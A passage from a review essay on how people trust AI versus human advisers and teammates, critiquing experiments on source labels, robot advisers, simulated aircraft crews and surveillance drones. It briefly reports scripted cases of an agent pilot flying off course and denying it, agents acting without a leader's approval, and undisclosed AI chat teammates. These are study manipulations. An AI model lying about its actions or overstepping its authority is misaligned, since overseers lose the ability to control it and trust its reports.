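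Smith and colleagues conclude that explanations help most when people already agree with the AI. Their regression doesn't support this, because none of its tests for a combined effect of agreement and explanation came close to significance. The link between agreement and trust has better support, but the correlation was modest, at 0.15 in the Reddit sample and 0.22 in the smaller sample from Amazon's MTurk, a marketplace for online tasks. Part of that correlation may come from the questionnaire, which included statements about whether the decision-maker's approach matched the participant's own.

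The pilot had no human decision-maker, so it can't show whether people trust machines less than they trust other people. Agreement might have raised participants' trust in a human medic just as much. To find out, researchers would have to tell half of the participants that a human medic made the same choices. If agreement raised trust in both sources by the same factor, its effect would be a general feature of how people take advice.

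Other experiments suggest that people may judge advice partly by whether it matches what they already believe, whether it comes from a person or a machine. Students in Van Gerwen's experiment found recommendations more biased when they disagreed with them, whether the recommendation carried the analyst's name or the algorithm's. Landrum's participants preferred advice that matched common expectations, about equally strongly for the nurse and the two machines. An operator who thinks a vehicle is civilian may therefore doubt an agent's "hostile" label mainly because it contradicts her, and she would doubt a human analyst's label for the same reason.

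### Why the results point in different directions

Psychologists often attribute the mixed results to the type of task. People seem more willing to take a machine's advice on questions that data can answer, and prefer a person's advice on matters of taste or personal circumstance. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *A race to belief*, gave 102 Colombian university students 30 imaginary situations and asked whether they would turn to an AI or a person for guidance. The students leaned towards the AI on factual questions and towards people on social ones.

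Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas also analysed how long the students took to answer, using a model in which a person gathers evidence for each option until she has enough to choose. The students' starting point was almost neutral, at 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 favours neither option. Evidence then built up towards the AI for factual questions, at a rate of 1.26, and towards people for social ones, at a rate of 0.70. This suggests that the students had no general preference for either source and chose according to the type of question. They chose whom to consult but saw no actual advice, so the study does not show whose answer they would accept.

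Wunderlich and colleagues describe a more specific theory from Qin and colleagues, in which people prefer an algorithm only if they think it is more capable than humans at the task and see no need for an answer tailored to the individual. Ethical dilemmas arguably fail the second condition, since they depend on the people involved. Match forecasts meet it but may fail the first, since fans may doubt that a computer understands sport better than an expert does. The theory fits the results for both tasks reasonably well.

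The theory explains the security-report results less well. Judging whether attackers will exploit a software flaw looks like a factual question with little need for tailoring, yet students disagreed more when the algorithm was named as the source. Defenders of the theory could reply that the students doubted the algorithm's capability, but that explanation can fit almost any result after the fact unless researchers measure perceived capability before showing any advice.

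Higher stakes didn't clearly make people more wary of machines in the health experiment. Every participant judged both a question about diet and one about chest pain, and the nurse's advantage over the machines didn't differ significantly between the two. Higher stakes do seem to have made people examine the message more closely. Participants rated surprising advice 0.48 points less credible than expected advice when the question was about chest pain, compared with 0.20 points when it was about diet. The patients were fictional, though, and participants might react differently if they would bear the consequences themselves. In Hüholt and Szech's delegation experiment, real consequences made people somewhat more willing to hand a moral choice to an AI.

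The effect of expertise depends on the kind of expertise. In the security experiment, students with security experience had about half the odds of other students of disagreeing with a recommendation. They were no better at identifying the wrong recommendations, so their greater agreement wasn't a sign of better judgement. Experience with machine learning made no measurable difference. Horowitz and Kahn, however, found that knowledge of AI matters. The relationship they found among 9,000 people was curved, and a sample of 57 students with similar degrees could hardly have revealed it.

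People may react differently to a source after seeing it fail, but participants in these experiments had little chance to see a failure. Wunderlich's participants gave their forecasts before the matches took place, and Landrum's never learned what happened to the patients. The security students received wrong recommendations but mostly seem not to have noticed the errors. So the lower acceptance of machine advice in some of these studies must come largely from beliefs that participants already held. That contradicts the simplest version of the theory that people expect machines to be nearly perfect, because people with that expectation would have trusted the machine more at the start.

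### Quality, authority and accountability

A serious objection to source-label experiments is that a label changes more than the identity of the source. "Senior analyst" implies competence. It also implies a person whom the operator can question and whom a commander can hold responsible. If people prefer the analyst's advice, they may be responding to any of these, and might have no preference for humans as such. The labels in the four experiments differ considerably in what they imply:

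| Experiment | Human source | Machine source | Effect of the machine label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gerwen and colleagues | Named senior analyst with over 15 years of experience | Established algorithm with high accuracy scores | More disagreement |
| Meincke and colleagues | Expert columnist | AI | Fewer people choose its answer |
| Landrum and colleagues | Named, licensed nurse | AI nurse trained on medical data, or ChatGPT | Lower credibility |
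| Wunderlich and colleagues | "Expert" | "AI" | No reliable difference in influence |

The machine did worst where the human source had a specific professional status. The only experiment in which it had no reliable disadvantage used the simplest labels. This is what we would expect if the objection were right, but the tasks also differed, so four experiments can't confirm it.

Participants in the ethics experiment also rated each answer for usefulness on a seven-point scale. The published regression implies that naming the sources raised the average rating of the expert's advice from about 4.94 to 5.18 and lowered that of the AI's advice from about 5.05 to 4.90. More than half of the change in the gap came from the expert's higher rating, and the fall for the AI wasn't statistically significant by itself. The apparent aversion to the AI may therefore be partly respect for a well-known ethicist.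 Naming an unknown member of the public as the human source might have produced no gap, or even a gap in the AI's favour.

Researchers can test how much a source's quality matters by varying it separately from whether the source is human or machine. In the simplest version, they describe each source as either an expert or a novice, which gives four combinations. If people prefer the human only because they assume the human is better, the preference should disappear when the two are described as equally good. If it remains, something else about the source must matter.

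Research on operators has used this approach for two decades. Madhavan's 2005 dissertation, *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree and Reliability on Operators' Utilization of Decision Support Systems*, studied the source of the advice together with its "pedigree", or perceived expertise, and its actual reliability. Separating pedigree from reliability matters because an operator can expect a lot from an adviser that performs badly. Madhavan and Wiegmann later reported that low expectations can also do harm. When they presented an automated aid as a novice, operators seemed especially sensitive to its "easy" errors, in which it missed a target that the operators could plainly see.

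In *Who's the real expert here?*, participants chose a route for a military convoy threatened by roadside bombs and insurgents, with advice from a human and an automated adviser. The researchers varied the descriptions of the advisers to make one seem more expert than the other, and measured trust and reliance. Participants were biased towards trusting the human, and the bias reversed only when the automated adviser was described as far more expert. This fits Rieger, Kugler and colleagues' finding that people trusted an AI more than a human novice.

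Describing a source as high quality doesn't always make people trust it more. Landrum and colleagues expected their specialised AI nurse to seem more credible than ChatGPT because they had described it as trained on medical data, but it did not. They suggest that ChatGPT may have benefited from being familiar, or that people already thought it competent in medicine. Horowitz and Kahn, by contrast, found that describing the human or AI aid as highly competent or less competent did make a difference. A claim of competence may need to be explicit, since "trained on medical data" leaves participants to infer how often the system is right.

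People who were sceptical of doctors and preferred to manage their own health rated the AI nurse as slightly more competent than others did (a correlation of 0.18), and the human nurse as less benevolent. A professional title can thus lower trust as well as raise it, depending on what a person thinks of the profession. An operator who has had bad experiences with intelligence analysts, for example, might trust an aircraft's label more than an analyst's.

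Accountability is harder to separate from identity, because people can be penalised for their decisions and algorithms can't. A nurse can lose her licence, for example, and an analyst can lose his job. A person in an official role also has authority over others. In 2002 a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were on a collision course, and automated systems told one pilot to climb and the other to descend. The second pilot descended as instructed, but the first obeyed an air traffic controller who told him to descend too, and the planes collided. The first pilot may have trusted the controller's judgement more than the system's, but he may also have been used to doing what controllers say.

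An experiment by Whyte with military professionals and workshop participants, summarised by van Gerwen and colleagues, provides some evidence on accountability. In a scenario about conflict in cyberspace, participants were averse to intelligence from an algorithm unless they believed that people were involved in producing it, even though the information was the same in both cases. Like the officers in the attitude surveys, they seem to have objected less to the algorithm than to the absence of human oversight.

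Even so, "people are involved" could mean that participants assumed someone had checked the algorithm's work and removed its errors, or that they wanted someone to answer for the consequences. To separate these explanations, researchers could tell every participant that the aircraft's labels have been right 92 per cent of the time and that nobody reviews them before they reach the operator. They could then tell only half that a named officer is responsible for any mistake. If that half accepted more of the labels, the reason would be accountability, because the stated accuracy and the amount of checking would be the same for everyone.

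## Experiments in which a person or a machine holds the same place in a team

Most participants in source-label experiments read advice from someone they never meet, and the experiment ends within an hour. An operator may work with the same agent for months. She depends on it to do its part of the job, sees it perform both well and badly, and shares the consequences if the mission fails. To study trust in conditions closer to these, researchers give a person and a machine the same role in a team and compare how the other members treat them.

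Repeated contact gives operators evidence, so if Guo and Yang's formula is right, a gap in trust that comes only from the word "machine" should shrink over months of work. Shared work and joint results have less predictable effects. An operator who can't finish her own task without the agent has a strong reason to notice its mistakes, but she may also blame it for a failure that was partly hers.

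Researchers have less control in these experiments than in studies of written advice, where they can keep every word identical. A person and a robot who each spend three months with someone will differ in voice, timing and humour, and any of these could explain a difference in trust at the end.

### Three months with a robot or a human adviser

In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) followed 62 US military cadets, average age 19, through a course in military strategy. For three months each cadet worked in a simulated command centre with an adviser who gathered intelligence, validated targets and analysed threats. Twenty-one cadets, chosen at random, had a human adviser, and the other 41 had a humanoid robot with the same duties.

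At the end, the cadets faced a wartime dilemma in which every option would kill millions of people. The five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians, with about 6 million deaths, to sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers, with about 4 million, the lowest total. Cadets chose first on their own, again after the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, and a third time after the adviser recommended the opposite, minimising civilian deaths.

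The first recommendation led 10 of the 21 cadets with a human adviser (47.6 per cent) and 20 of the 41 with a robot adviser (48.8 per cent) to change their answer. In both groups the median answer moved one step towards fewer deaths overall. After the second recommendation, all 10 cadets who had changed their answer with the human adviser changed it again, as did 18 of the 20 who had done so with the robot.

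The cadets' written comments differed much more between the human and robot advisers. One cadet wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer," and another wrote that the robot "does not know moral correctness". Of the cadets with a human adviser, one called him an idiot and another couldn't remember who he was after three months, but none doubted that he was capable of moral reasoning.

These comments are compatible with the cadets' choices if the cadets treated the recommendation as an argument to assess. Many who moved towards the robot's advice explained that the new option killed fewer people, which they could check from the list. Tossell and colleagues distinguish trust in an adviser's values from trust in its knowledge and reasoning, and a cadet could rely on the robot's knowledge and reasoning without trusting its values. Similarly, an operator might accept an aircraft's count of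 the vehicles at a house but disregard its recommendation on whether to attack them.

It's also unclear how much of the change in the cadets' answers the advisers caused. No group answered the question a second time without advice, and people who have to reconsider a dreadful choice may change their minds anyway. No group met the robot for the first time on the last day either, so the experiment can't show whether three months of contact made it more persuasive. The recommendation arrived as written text, so the final task resembles a source-label experiment that follows a long period of contact.

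Tossell and colleagues conclude that robots can influence moral judgements as effectively as people. The two percentages are almost identical, but the groups were small and one was twice the size of the other. A rough calculation from the counts gives a 95 per cent range for the difference of about 25 percentage points in the human's favour to 27 in the robot's. The robot could be considerably more or less influential than the person, and a study of this size might not detect the difference.

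Researchers who want to claim that two groups are alike need an equivalence test. They decide in advance on the smallest difference that would matter, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. Tossell and colleagues set that limit at 0.75 points on the five-point scale, but they didn't publish the test's result, only that the differences weren't statistically significant. The cadets' first answers had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so the limit was wide enough that even a successful test wouldn't have ruled out a moderate difference.

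Every cadet also heard the two recommendations in the same order. Most had started closer to protecting civilians, so following the second recommendation meant moving back towards their original position. Nineteen cadets finished more protective of civilians than they started, and only one finished less so. Reversing the order for half of the cadets would show whether they were yielding to the latest advice or returning to their own view. The war was also imaginary, so it is unknown whether they would have changed their positions as easily with real lives at stake.

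### The same failures from a person and a robot

The cadets never found out whether a recommendation was right, so their reactions don't show how people treat a teammate who fails. *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions* (Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues, 2022) tested this with the investment game from Alarcon's earlier report. Each of 44 participants started with $50 of real money and lent up to $13 a round to the runner, the partner in the maze. The moves of both the human and the robot runner came from recordings, so the two played identically.

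In rounds three and four of five, the runner let the participant down. For some participants it ran into buildings and searched areas without boxes. For others it played well but returned less than it had promised, or mainly collected boxes whose value it could keep. The participant got the same amount back in each case, and only the apparent reason differed.

Poor play lowered ratings of the runner's ability the most, and did so equally for the person and the robot. None of the failures affected trust in the two partners differently. Participants also lent more to the robot than to the person as the rounds went on. These results fit poorly with the theory that people expect machines to be nearly perfect, and with the later laboratory study in Alarcon's report, where ratings fell further for the robot.

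The sample is too small to settle the disagreement. The 44 participants were split across two kinds of partner and three kinds of failure, which left about seven people in each combination, enough to detect only a very large difference between robot and person. The robot also sat on a desk near the participant, while the person went to another room, so participants may have lent the robot more because it was there with them.

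### A hidden person in the machine's role

Members of a flight crew depend on each other, whereas a runner in the maze needs nothing from the lender once the round has begun. *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with a simulated surveillance aircraft that needs a crew of three. The navigator plans the route, and the pilot controls heading, altitude and speed. The photographer takes pictures of the targets and has to negotiate with the pilot, because a photograph fails if the aircraft is too high or too fast.

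Forty-four students formed 22 pairs, each with a navigator and a photographer. The researchers told them that the pilot was a synthetic agent, but a trained experimenter in another room played the pilot through text messages. Bhatti and colleagues also used this technique, known as the Wizard of Oz method. It lets researchers study a machine teammate before anyone can build one, and decide exactly when it will fail.

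The researchers planned several kinds of failure. Sometimes the display shared by the pilot and photographer broke down, the pilot misunderstood a message, or the pilot didn't anticipate what the team needed. In the last ten minutes of the final mission, a simulated cyberattack made the pilot fly towards enemy territory and deny it.

Each team flew ten missions of up to 40 minutes, in two sessions one or two weeks apart. Participants answered a trust questionnaire after the fourth mission and again after the tenth. Trust in the pilot fell between the two questionnaires, as much in teams that performed well as in teams that performed badly. The lowest-performing teams trusted the pilot less than the others did. Low- and medium-performing teams also reported lower trust in their human teammates.

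The second questionnaire came shortly after the pilot had flown off course and denied it, so trust may have fallen because of that behavior rather than disappointment with machines. A human pilot who did the same would surely lose trust too. McNeese and colleagues had no teams with an openly human pilot, so they can't say whether a human would have lost less.

The link between trust and performance is just as hard to interpret. Distrust may have made crews slower to share information, or crews may have come to distrust the pilot because they missed their targets. The second explanation seems at least partly right, because members of struggling teams also trusted their human teammates less. McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *Trust and Team Performance in Human–Autonomy Teaming*, report the same pattern from the same kind of experiment, but the two abstracts are worded so similarly that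 the article is probably not independent confirmation.

An earlier experiment in this simulator included all-human crews. According to McNeese and colleagues, crews with a software pilot performed as well as the human crews but communicated and coordinated less well. Teams with similar scores can therefore differ in how their members work together, and a researcher who infers trust from the score alone would miss that difference.

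One weakness of the Wizard of Oz method is that the hidden person has to pretend to understand less than she does. The experimenter who played the pilot used a restricted vocabulary, modelled on a real software pilot's, and participants had to choose their messages from templates. If they trusted the pilot less than each other, they may have been reacting to the stilted conversation. Bhatti and colleagues' script raises the same problem.

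The researchers also scripted the pilot's failures, so they could include only errors they had thought of beforehand. Real software sometimes fails in ways its designers didn't foresee and no human would imitate, such as labelling one photograph correctly and an almost identical one wrongly. Experimenters may also become more fluent over 22 teams, or respond more warmly to a friendly pair, which would make the "machine" slightly different for each team.

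Participants must also believe the cover story. If they suspect that a person is controlling the supposed machine, they are no longer rating a machine, so researchers need to ask about such suspicions before revealing the deception.

The design would be far more informative about people and machines if the experimenter followed the same script in every team but introduced herself as a human pilot to half of them. Both groups would then experience the same stilted messages and failures, and would differ only in their belief about the pilot.

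### Trust in the vehicle and trust in the team

Researchers tested whether a machine's failure makes its teammates lose confidence in the machine, in one another or in the whole team. They used a simulation of remotely controlled combat vehicles, built in the video game Minecraft. Each team had two operators, who each controlled one vehicle, and a coordinator who tracked the mission. Hidden experimenters performed the vehicles' "autonomous" functions, such as warning an operator about possible infantry. After each of six phases, the 44 operators rated on a seven-point scale how much they could rely on their vehicle, the other operator, the coordinator and the team.

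After the first phase, operators trusted the vehicle at least as much as each other, with ratings averaged over both operators of about 6.4 for the vehicle and 6.2 for the fellow operator. In the third phase, one of the two vehicles broke down and the other had to help it. Trust in the vehicles dropped to about 5.3, while ratings of the other operator, the coordinator and the team stayed at 6.3 or above. By the fifth phase, trust in the vehicles had returned to 6.3. Trust in the team showed no reliable change over the experiment.

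The drop was clearest among operators in one of the two roles. For most of them, the other operator's vehicle had broken down, and their own working vehicle had to leave its task to carry out the rescue. In Lee and See's terms, these operators' trust was specific enough to distinguish the machine from the team, but perhaps not to distinguish a working vehicle from a broken one.

The experiment doesn't show that operators forgive people more readily than machines, because the script included no comparable failure by a human member. For a fair comparison, the coordinator in some teams would have to send a vehicle to the wrong place and delay them as long as the breakdown did. If trust in the coordinator also fell by a full point, the cause would be the failure and not the kind of teammate.

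### Teammates who don't say they are machines

Language models can now take a place in a team without a hidden experimenter, and they write fluently enough for researchers to leave their identity unannounced. This makes it possible to separate who a teammate really is from who the others believe it to be. Most of the experiments above change both at once or hold both fixed:

| Design | Who produces the behaviour | What participants believe | What a difference in trust can reflect |
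|---|---|---|---|
| Source-label experiment | The same source for everyone | Researchers vary it | Belief |
| Openly human or robot teammate | A person or a robot | The truth | Belief, behaviour or both |
| Wizard of Oz, no openly human group | A hidden person | A machine | No human–machine comparison |
| Undisclosed AI teammate | A person or an AI | Their own guess | Mainly behaviour |

In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) put 786 people into three-member chat groups to rank survival equipment, discuss an ethical dilemma or write creatively. Some groups were entirely human, and others included one or two AI agents instructed to be either supportive or contrarian. The researchers did not mention AI until after the discussion, when they asked participants whether they thought each teammate was human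 or AI.

Participants were close to guessing which teammates were AI, labelling 32 per cent of the AI teammates and 28 per cent of the humans as AI. Their trust ratings averaged 5.22 for AI teammates and 5.47 for human ones, a small but statistically reliable gap. The agents' manner made a much larger difference to trust, which averaged 5.57 for supportive agents and 4.87 for contrarian ones.

Participants could barely tell which teammates were machines, so the gap of 0.25 points probably came from how the agents behaved. Part of it may come from the researchers' instructions. They told half of the agents to disagree, which lowered the AI average, while the supportive half scored slightly higher than the human teammates. With fewer contrarian agents, the gap might have vanished or reversed.

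In groups with one AI and two humans, a statistical model identified the AI 95 per cent of the time from features of the conversations, such as the variety of words and how often small grammatical words appeared. Participants tended to look for other signs, such as quick replies or a scripted tone, which had little to do with who was a machine.

Their guesses were related to how human and trustworthy a teammate had seemed. Believing a teammate to be an AI may have lowered trust in it, but the influence could also run the other way, since someone who found a teammate irritating may have decided afterwards that it must be a machine. Only an experiment that assigns the belief at random, as a source label does, can rule out this second explanation. Researchers could separate the effects of belief and behaviour by giving half of the groups a true label for each teammate and the other half a false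 one.

In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) studied how undisclosed AI agents affect the whole team. In ten-minute discussions with 905 participants, contrarian agents lowered both the quality of the discussion and psychological safety, the sense that members can speak up without being punished. Supportive agents improved the discussion and left psychological safety unchanged. These effects remained after the researchers controlled for how well each participant could detect AI, so a teammate's manner can affect a group whether or not its members know that the teammate is an AI.

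The two experiments used nearly the same tasks and groups and may share participants, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmations. Neither instructed any humans to be supportive or contrarian. A person told to object to everything might have damaged the discussion just as much, so the result may apply to disagreeable teammates in general, not only to machines. Operators also usually know which of their teammates is a machine, so the practical lesson for them is narrower. An agent's style of communication can change their trust in it even if its decisions stay the same.

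### One labelled partner in a group

*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) reports an experiment in which three people and a computer program played ten rounds of a game. Each player received 100 tokens and decided how many to give to a common pot, which grew by half and was then divided equally among the four. A player therefore got back only 37.5 per cent of each token she gave, but the group earned the most if everyone gave everything. The researchers varied only the program's label, telling some groups that the fourth player was human and others that it was an AI.

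Among 236 participants, the label made almost no difference to contributions, which averaged 0.4 tokens lower in groups with a supposed AI. An equivalence test by Mutzner and colleagues ruled out a difference of more than 5 tokens in either direction. Participants' ratings of how trustworthy and fair their group was didn't differ reliably either. Those who had played with the "AI" called it trustworthy and part of the team, but saw it more as a tool than as a teammate.

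The test is good evidence that the label had little effect in this game, with some reservations. The researchers hadn't registered it in advance, and 44 participants said afterwards that they had doubted the description of their group, although leaving them out didn't change the conclusion. The main analysis also treats people in the same group as independent, even though they saw and responded to each other's contributions, so the true margin of error is probably wider than the published one.

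A more important limitation is that after each round participants learned only the group's total, not what each player had given. The other players' contributions also didn't differ reliably between groups where the program gave all its tokens every round and groups where it gave none. If people barely respond to how much a partner gives, it isn't surprising that they ignore whether the partner is a person or a machine.

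Mutzner and colleagues make much the same point when they call the equivalence "bounded". They contrast their result with that of Makovi and colleagues, who found that people cooperate less when they believe all their partners are machines. An operator who sees only that her team has photographed 20 targets is in a similar position to the players in Mutzner's study. If her screen shows which aircraft or analyst mislabelled a target, she can distrust that teammate in particular, and it may matter again whether the teammate is described as a human or a machine.

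### Who answers for the team's mistakes

Members of a team that fails also have to decide who was responsible, often without knowing who made the error. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, put this question to about 1,800 people in four studies. Participants read that a human bank worker and a partner, either another human or an AI system, had processed loans wrongly. The story didn't indicate which of them was at fault. Participants then divided the responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100, where a higher number meant more for the bank worker, or for the participant if she had imagined herself as that worker.

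People assigned more responsibility to a human whose partner was an AI than to one whose partner was another person. Participants who imagined that their own team had discriminated against applicants rated their own responsibility at 47.8 with an AI partner and 40.8 with a human one. When participants judged a stranger whose team had falsified clients' finances, the ratings were about 65 and 51. For a filing error that only caused extra work, they were 65 and 54, so the seriousness of the harm made no measurable difference.

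Nyilasy and colleagues call this "AI-induced human responsibility" and explain it by perceived autonomy. Participants thought an AI could act less freely than a person, so they considered its human partner more in control. In the second study, these autonomy ratings statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect. But participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have decided first that the human was to blame and then described her as the one in control.

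The effect shifts the shares but doesn't always leave the human with the larger one. In the first study, participants with an AI partner still placed themselves slightly below the middle of the slider. In the three later studies, the human's average share was above 50 whenever the partner was an AI.

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl found that people escaped punishment more easily when they delegated a decision to a machine. Their result may differ from Nyilasy's because their decision-makers had handed the choice over, while Nyilasy's bank workers were doing the job together with the AI. An operator who reviews the aircraft's labels alongside it might therefore be blamed more for a wrong label than one who let the aircraft decide alone, though neither experiment compared the two arrangements.

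Operators have another reason to check a machine they trust if they expect to be held responsible for its mistakes. An operator who trusts an aircraft and an analyst equally may still check the aircraft's labels more often if she has to answer for its mistakes while the analyst answers for his own.

Nyilasy's participants had nothing to lose by accepting responsibility, because the bank, the loans and the audit were imaginary. The researchers found it striking that people accepted blame they could have passed to a machine. A loan officer who faced dismissal might be quicker to blame the software.

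## Experiments with one operator and several vehicles

An operator responsible for four aircraft can't watch them all as closely as she could watch one, so her trust in each affects which camera she looks at and which labels she checks. *Teammates Instead of Tools* summarises research in which operators tracked targets better with two vehicles but found three or more difficult to manage. Schneider and colleagues reported in 2011 that an operator's workload with four self-navigating vehicles exceeded acceptable limits for most of the mission.

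Researchers have asked whether operators' trust changes as the vehicles take over more of each decision, and whether one vehicle's mistakes make operators doubt the others. Most of these experiments have no human teammate, so they provide little direct evidence of how operators would treat the same decisions from a person.

### Four aircraft at four levels of autonomy

Rebensky and colleagues ran the experiment with one operator and four surveillance aircraft for *Teammates Instead of Tools*. They recruited 49 adults and kept 41 for the analysis. The average age was 24, and more than half had never flown a drone. Participants trained with about ten minutes of slides and a three-minute practice mission. Each then flew four five-minute missions, one at each level of autonomy (manual, advice, consent and veto), in an order that varied between participants.

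The researchers told participants that the aircraft would be right about 90 per cent of the time. In each mission the aircraft found 24 targets and missed two others, and when they supplied labels, they got two of the 24 wrong. Participants received a new photograph about every 12 seconds while also watching four live cameras and looking for a road without enemies.

| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
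|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Distress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Workload, out of 100 | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| People who chose a wrong route | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Rated effectiveness, out of 5 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

Performance, stress and workload were all significantly better under consent and veto than under manual control and advice. Manual control and advice didn't differ reliably from each other, and neither did consent and veto.

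Under advice, participants did no better than with no labels, even though the labels were as accurate as those under consent. The main practical difference was that under consent the aircraft had already filled in the answer. One participant complained that under advice they still had to categorise each target, which took time. When photographs arrive every 12 seconds, a few extra clicks can matter, so part of the improvement under consent probably came from having fewer clicks to make.

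The score under veto should also be compared with what an idle participant would have scored, because the aircraft's labels stood even if the participant did nothing. The article gives both 24 and 26 as the number of targets in a mission, so there are two possible baselines. If the percentages count all 26 targets, an idle participant would have scored 22 out of 26, or 85 per cent, and the real participants added about one target per mission. If they count only the 24 targets that the aircraft found, an idle participant would have scored 92 per cent, and the real participants made the result slightly worse.

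The share of the aircraft's wrong labels that participants left uncorrected rose with each level of autonomy and was highest under veto. Participants also found fewer of the targets the aircraft had missed under veto than at any other level, including manual control. Rebensky and colleagues suggest that participants had become complacent. The screen may also have contributed, since under veto every label went straight to a list headed "solved", where nothing prompted participants to look at it.

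Rebensky and colleagues conclude that consent gave the best results overall, including for corrected labels and correct routes, but their figures favour advice on both measures. The differences in route choice are too small to support a ranking. Even the largest, four wrong choices under manual control against none under advice, gives a p value of .125 in a simple paired test.

A 2002 simulation by Ruff and colleagues, with automation that was 95 per cent reliable, also favoured consent. According to *Teammates Instead of Tools*, performance improved more when the aircraft asked for consent before acting than under manual control or full autonomy. This is probably because manual control did not reduce operators' workload, while full autonomy left them too far removed from the decision to notice problems in time. Ruff's operators also neglected to monitor the aircraft when they were busy with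 an unrelated task. The later experiment only partly supports the preference for consent, because consent and veto produced almost the same scores for targets, stress and workload, and differed mainly in how many errors people caught.

### Whether autonomy changed trust

Participants' ratings of their trust in the aircraft didn't differ reliably between the four levels of autonomy (p = .262). Well-calibrated operators would respond this way, because the aircraft were equally reliable throughout and participants knew roughly how reliable they were. But autonomy may still affect trust. With 41 people, a comparison of two levels has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations, so the experiment could easily have missed a smaller one.

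Participants seem to have relied on the aircraft more under veto. They let more errors stand but didn't report much more trust, so a researcher with only the questionnaire would have missed the change that mattered most for the convoy.

The number of photographs participants took by hand, the researchers' behavioural sign of distrust, did seem to vary. It was highest under advice and next highest under consent. The evidence for this pattern is weak, because an overall test of ratings and photographs together gave p = .06, just above the usual threshold of .05. Researchers run such a test first to reduce the risk of a false positive when they then test each measure separately. Rebensky and colleagues ran the separate tests anyway and invited readers to accept the .06.

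The separate result for photographs contains an inconsistency. The article gives an F value of 2.68, where F compares the differences between conditions with the variation expected by chance. For four conditions and 41 people, that corresponds to a p value of about .05, but the stated p value is .039. The effect size can help to find the mistake, because it follows from F:

effect size = 3F / (3F + 120)

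An F of 2.68 gives an effect size of 0.063, but the article reports 0.067, which requires an F of about 2.87. That F also gives a p of .039, so the printed F is probably a misprint and the p value correct. Even so, .039 wouldn't pass the stricter threshold of .025 that researchers often use when they test two measures. The article also reports no tests between individual levels for the photographs, so it's uncertain whether participants took more photographs under advice than under, say, manual control.

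Excluding participants could also have affected the result. The researchers removed eight people, two for limited English and six because their trust ratings or photograph counts were at least two standard deviations from the average. If an extreme score on either measure was enough, this rule would remove about four people in 47 even if scores were normally distributed. Those six may have been the participants who trusted the aircraft most or least. Removing them could have hidden a real effect of autonomy or made a weak one look more consistent, and only an analysis that included everyone would show which.

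A more basic problem is that the photographs reflect doubts about detection, while the experiment varied who labelled the targets. Participants took photographs when they thought an aircraft had flown past a target. Someone who doubted a label would have opened the existing photograph and changed the label. Taking photographs by hand was also the only way to record the two targets that the aircraft missed in every mission. Participants found more of these under advice and consent, where they also took the most photographs. Taking a photograph therefore counts as distrust in one analysis and as good performance in another. It also requires spare time, which participants had less of under manual control.

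The aircraft's messages also changed with the level of autonomy. Under advice, participants read that "Maverick thinks this is a FRIENDLY", and under consent that Maverick had "marked" it as one. Rebensky and colleagues suggest that "thinks" made people wonder why the aircraft thought so, which no message explained. Some participants said that wrong suggestions under advice made them second-guess themselves, and described consent as more accurate, although accuracy was the same. These reactions could have come from the verb, from having to choose an answer against the aircraft's suggestion, or from both. Using "marked" at every level would have ruled out the verb as a cause.

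None of the missions included a human analyst, so the experiment is evidence about how a machine should share a decision, but it does not show whether the operator would have trusted a person more. If advice did lower trust, the reason may be that people dislike suggestions they still have to act on, and they might have disliked them just as much from a colleague.

### Agents that stop asking for approval

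Rebensky's participants knew in advance how much authority the aircraft had. In *Put Words into Action*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Kroon (2025) studied what happens when agents take more authority during a mission. Thirty people each led a simulated search-and-rescue team with two artificial agents, one that moved freely and one under the leader's direct control. About a third of the way through, agents began to act without the leader's approval.

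An agent then tried to repair the damage. In one group it only promised to do better. In the other it also lowered its own level of automation and let the leader restrict its cooperation with the other agent. Kroon points out that earlier researchers had studied promises after a breach of trust but not what happens when an agent acts on them.

Trust ratings at three points in the mission showed no significant difference between the two strategies. If the groups were equal in size, each had 15 people, and the true difference had to be at least about one standard deviation for the study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Giving up authority could therefore have helped quite a lot without producing a significant result. The study also had no group in which the agent did nothing to repair trust, so a recovery in either group could have come from the passage of time or from uneventful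 work afterwards.

This kind of breach is hard to describe with Guo and Yang's formula, which counts each decision as a success or a failure. An agent that rescues a victim without permission has succeeded at the task but overstepped its role, so an operator might rate its ability higher than before and still want to restrict it. Kroon concluded from a thematic analysis of participants' answers that the team's communication and shared understanding didn't match their expectations, which suggests they were judging more than the agents' competence.

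Kroon also cites an experiment that comes closer to comparing human and machine authority. In teams of three that had to divide up tasks, the same increase in authority raised people's trust in a teammate, and their willingness to work with it, more when the teammate was a robot than when it was a human. People still rated the human more highly as a teammate, so preferring humans in general need not mean objecting more to a machine's authority. The summary doesn't include the size of either effect.

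### Whether one agent's errors lower trust in the others

Rebensky and colleagues varied which aircraft made errors from mission to mission, so that no single one would seem worse overall. Participants also rated each aircraft separately, but the researchers didn't publish those ratings, which could have shown whether people lost trust only in the aircraft that had mislabelled a target or in all four.

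When one agent's errors lower an operator's trust in other, reliable agents, this is called the pull-down effect, or sometimes contagion. Lopez and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, distinguish component-specific from system-wide trust with the example of a car whose adaptive cruise control fails. A driver with component-specific trust loses trust only in the cruise control, while one with system-wide trust also loses trust in the car's other automated functions, although they have worked perfectly. The distinction is close to what Lee and See call specificity.

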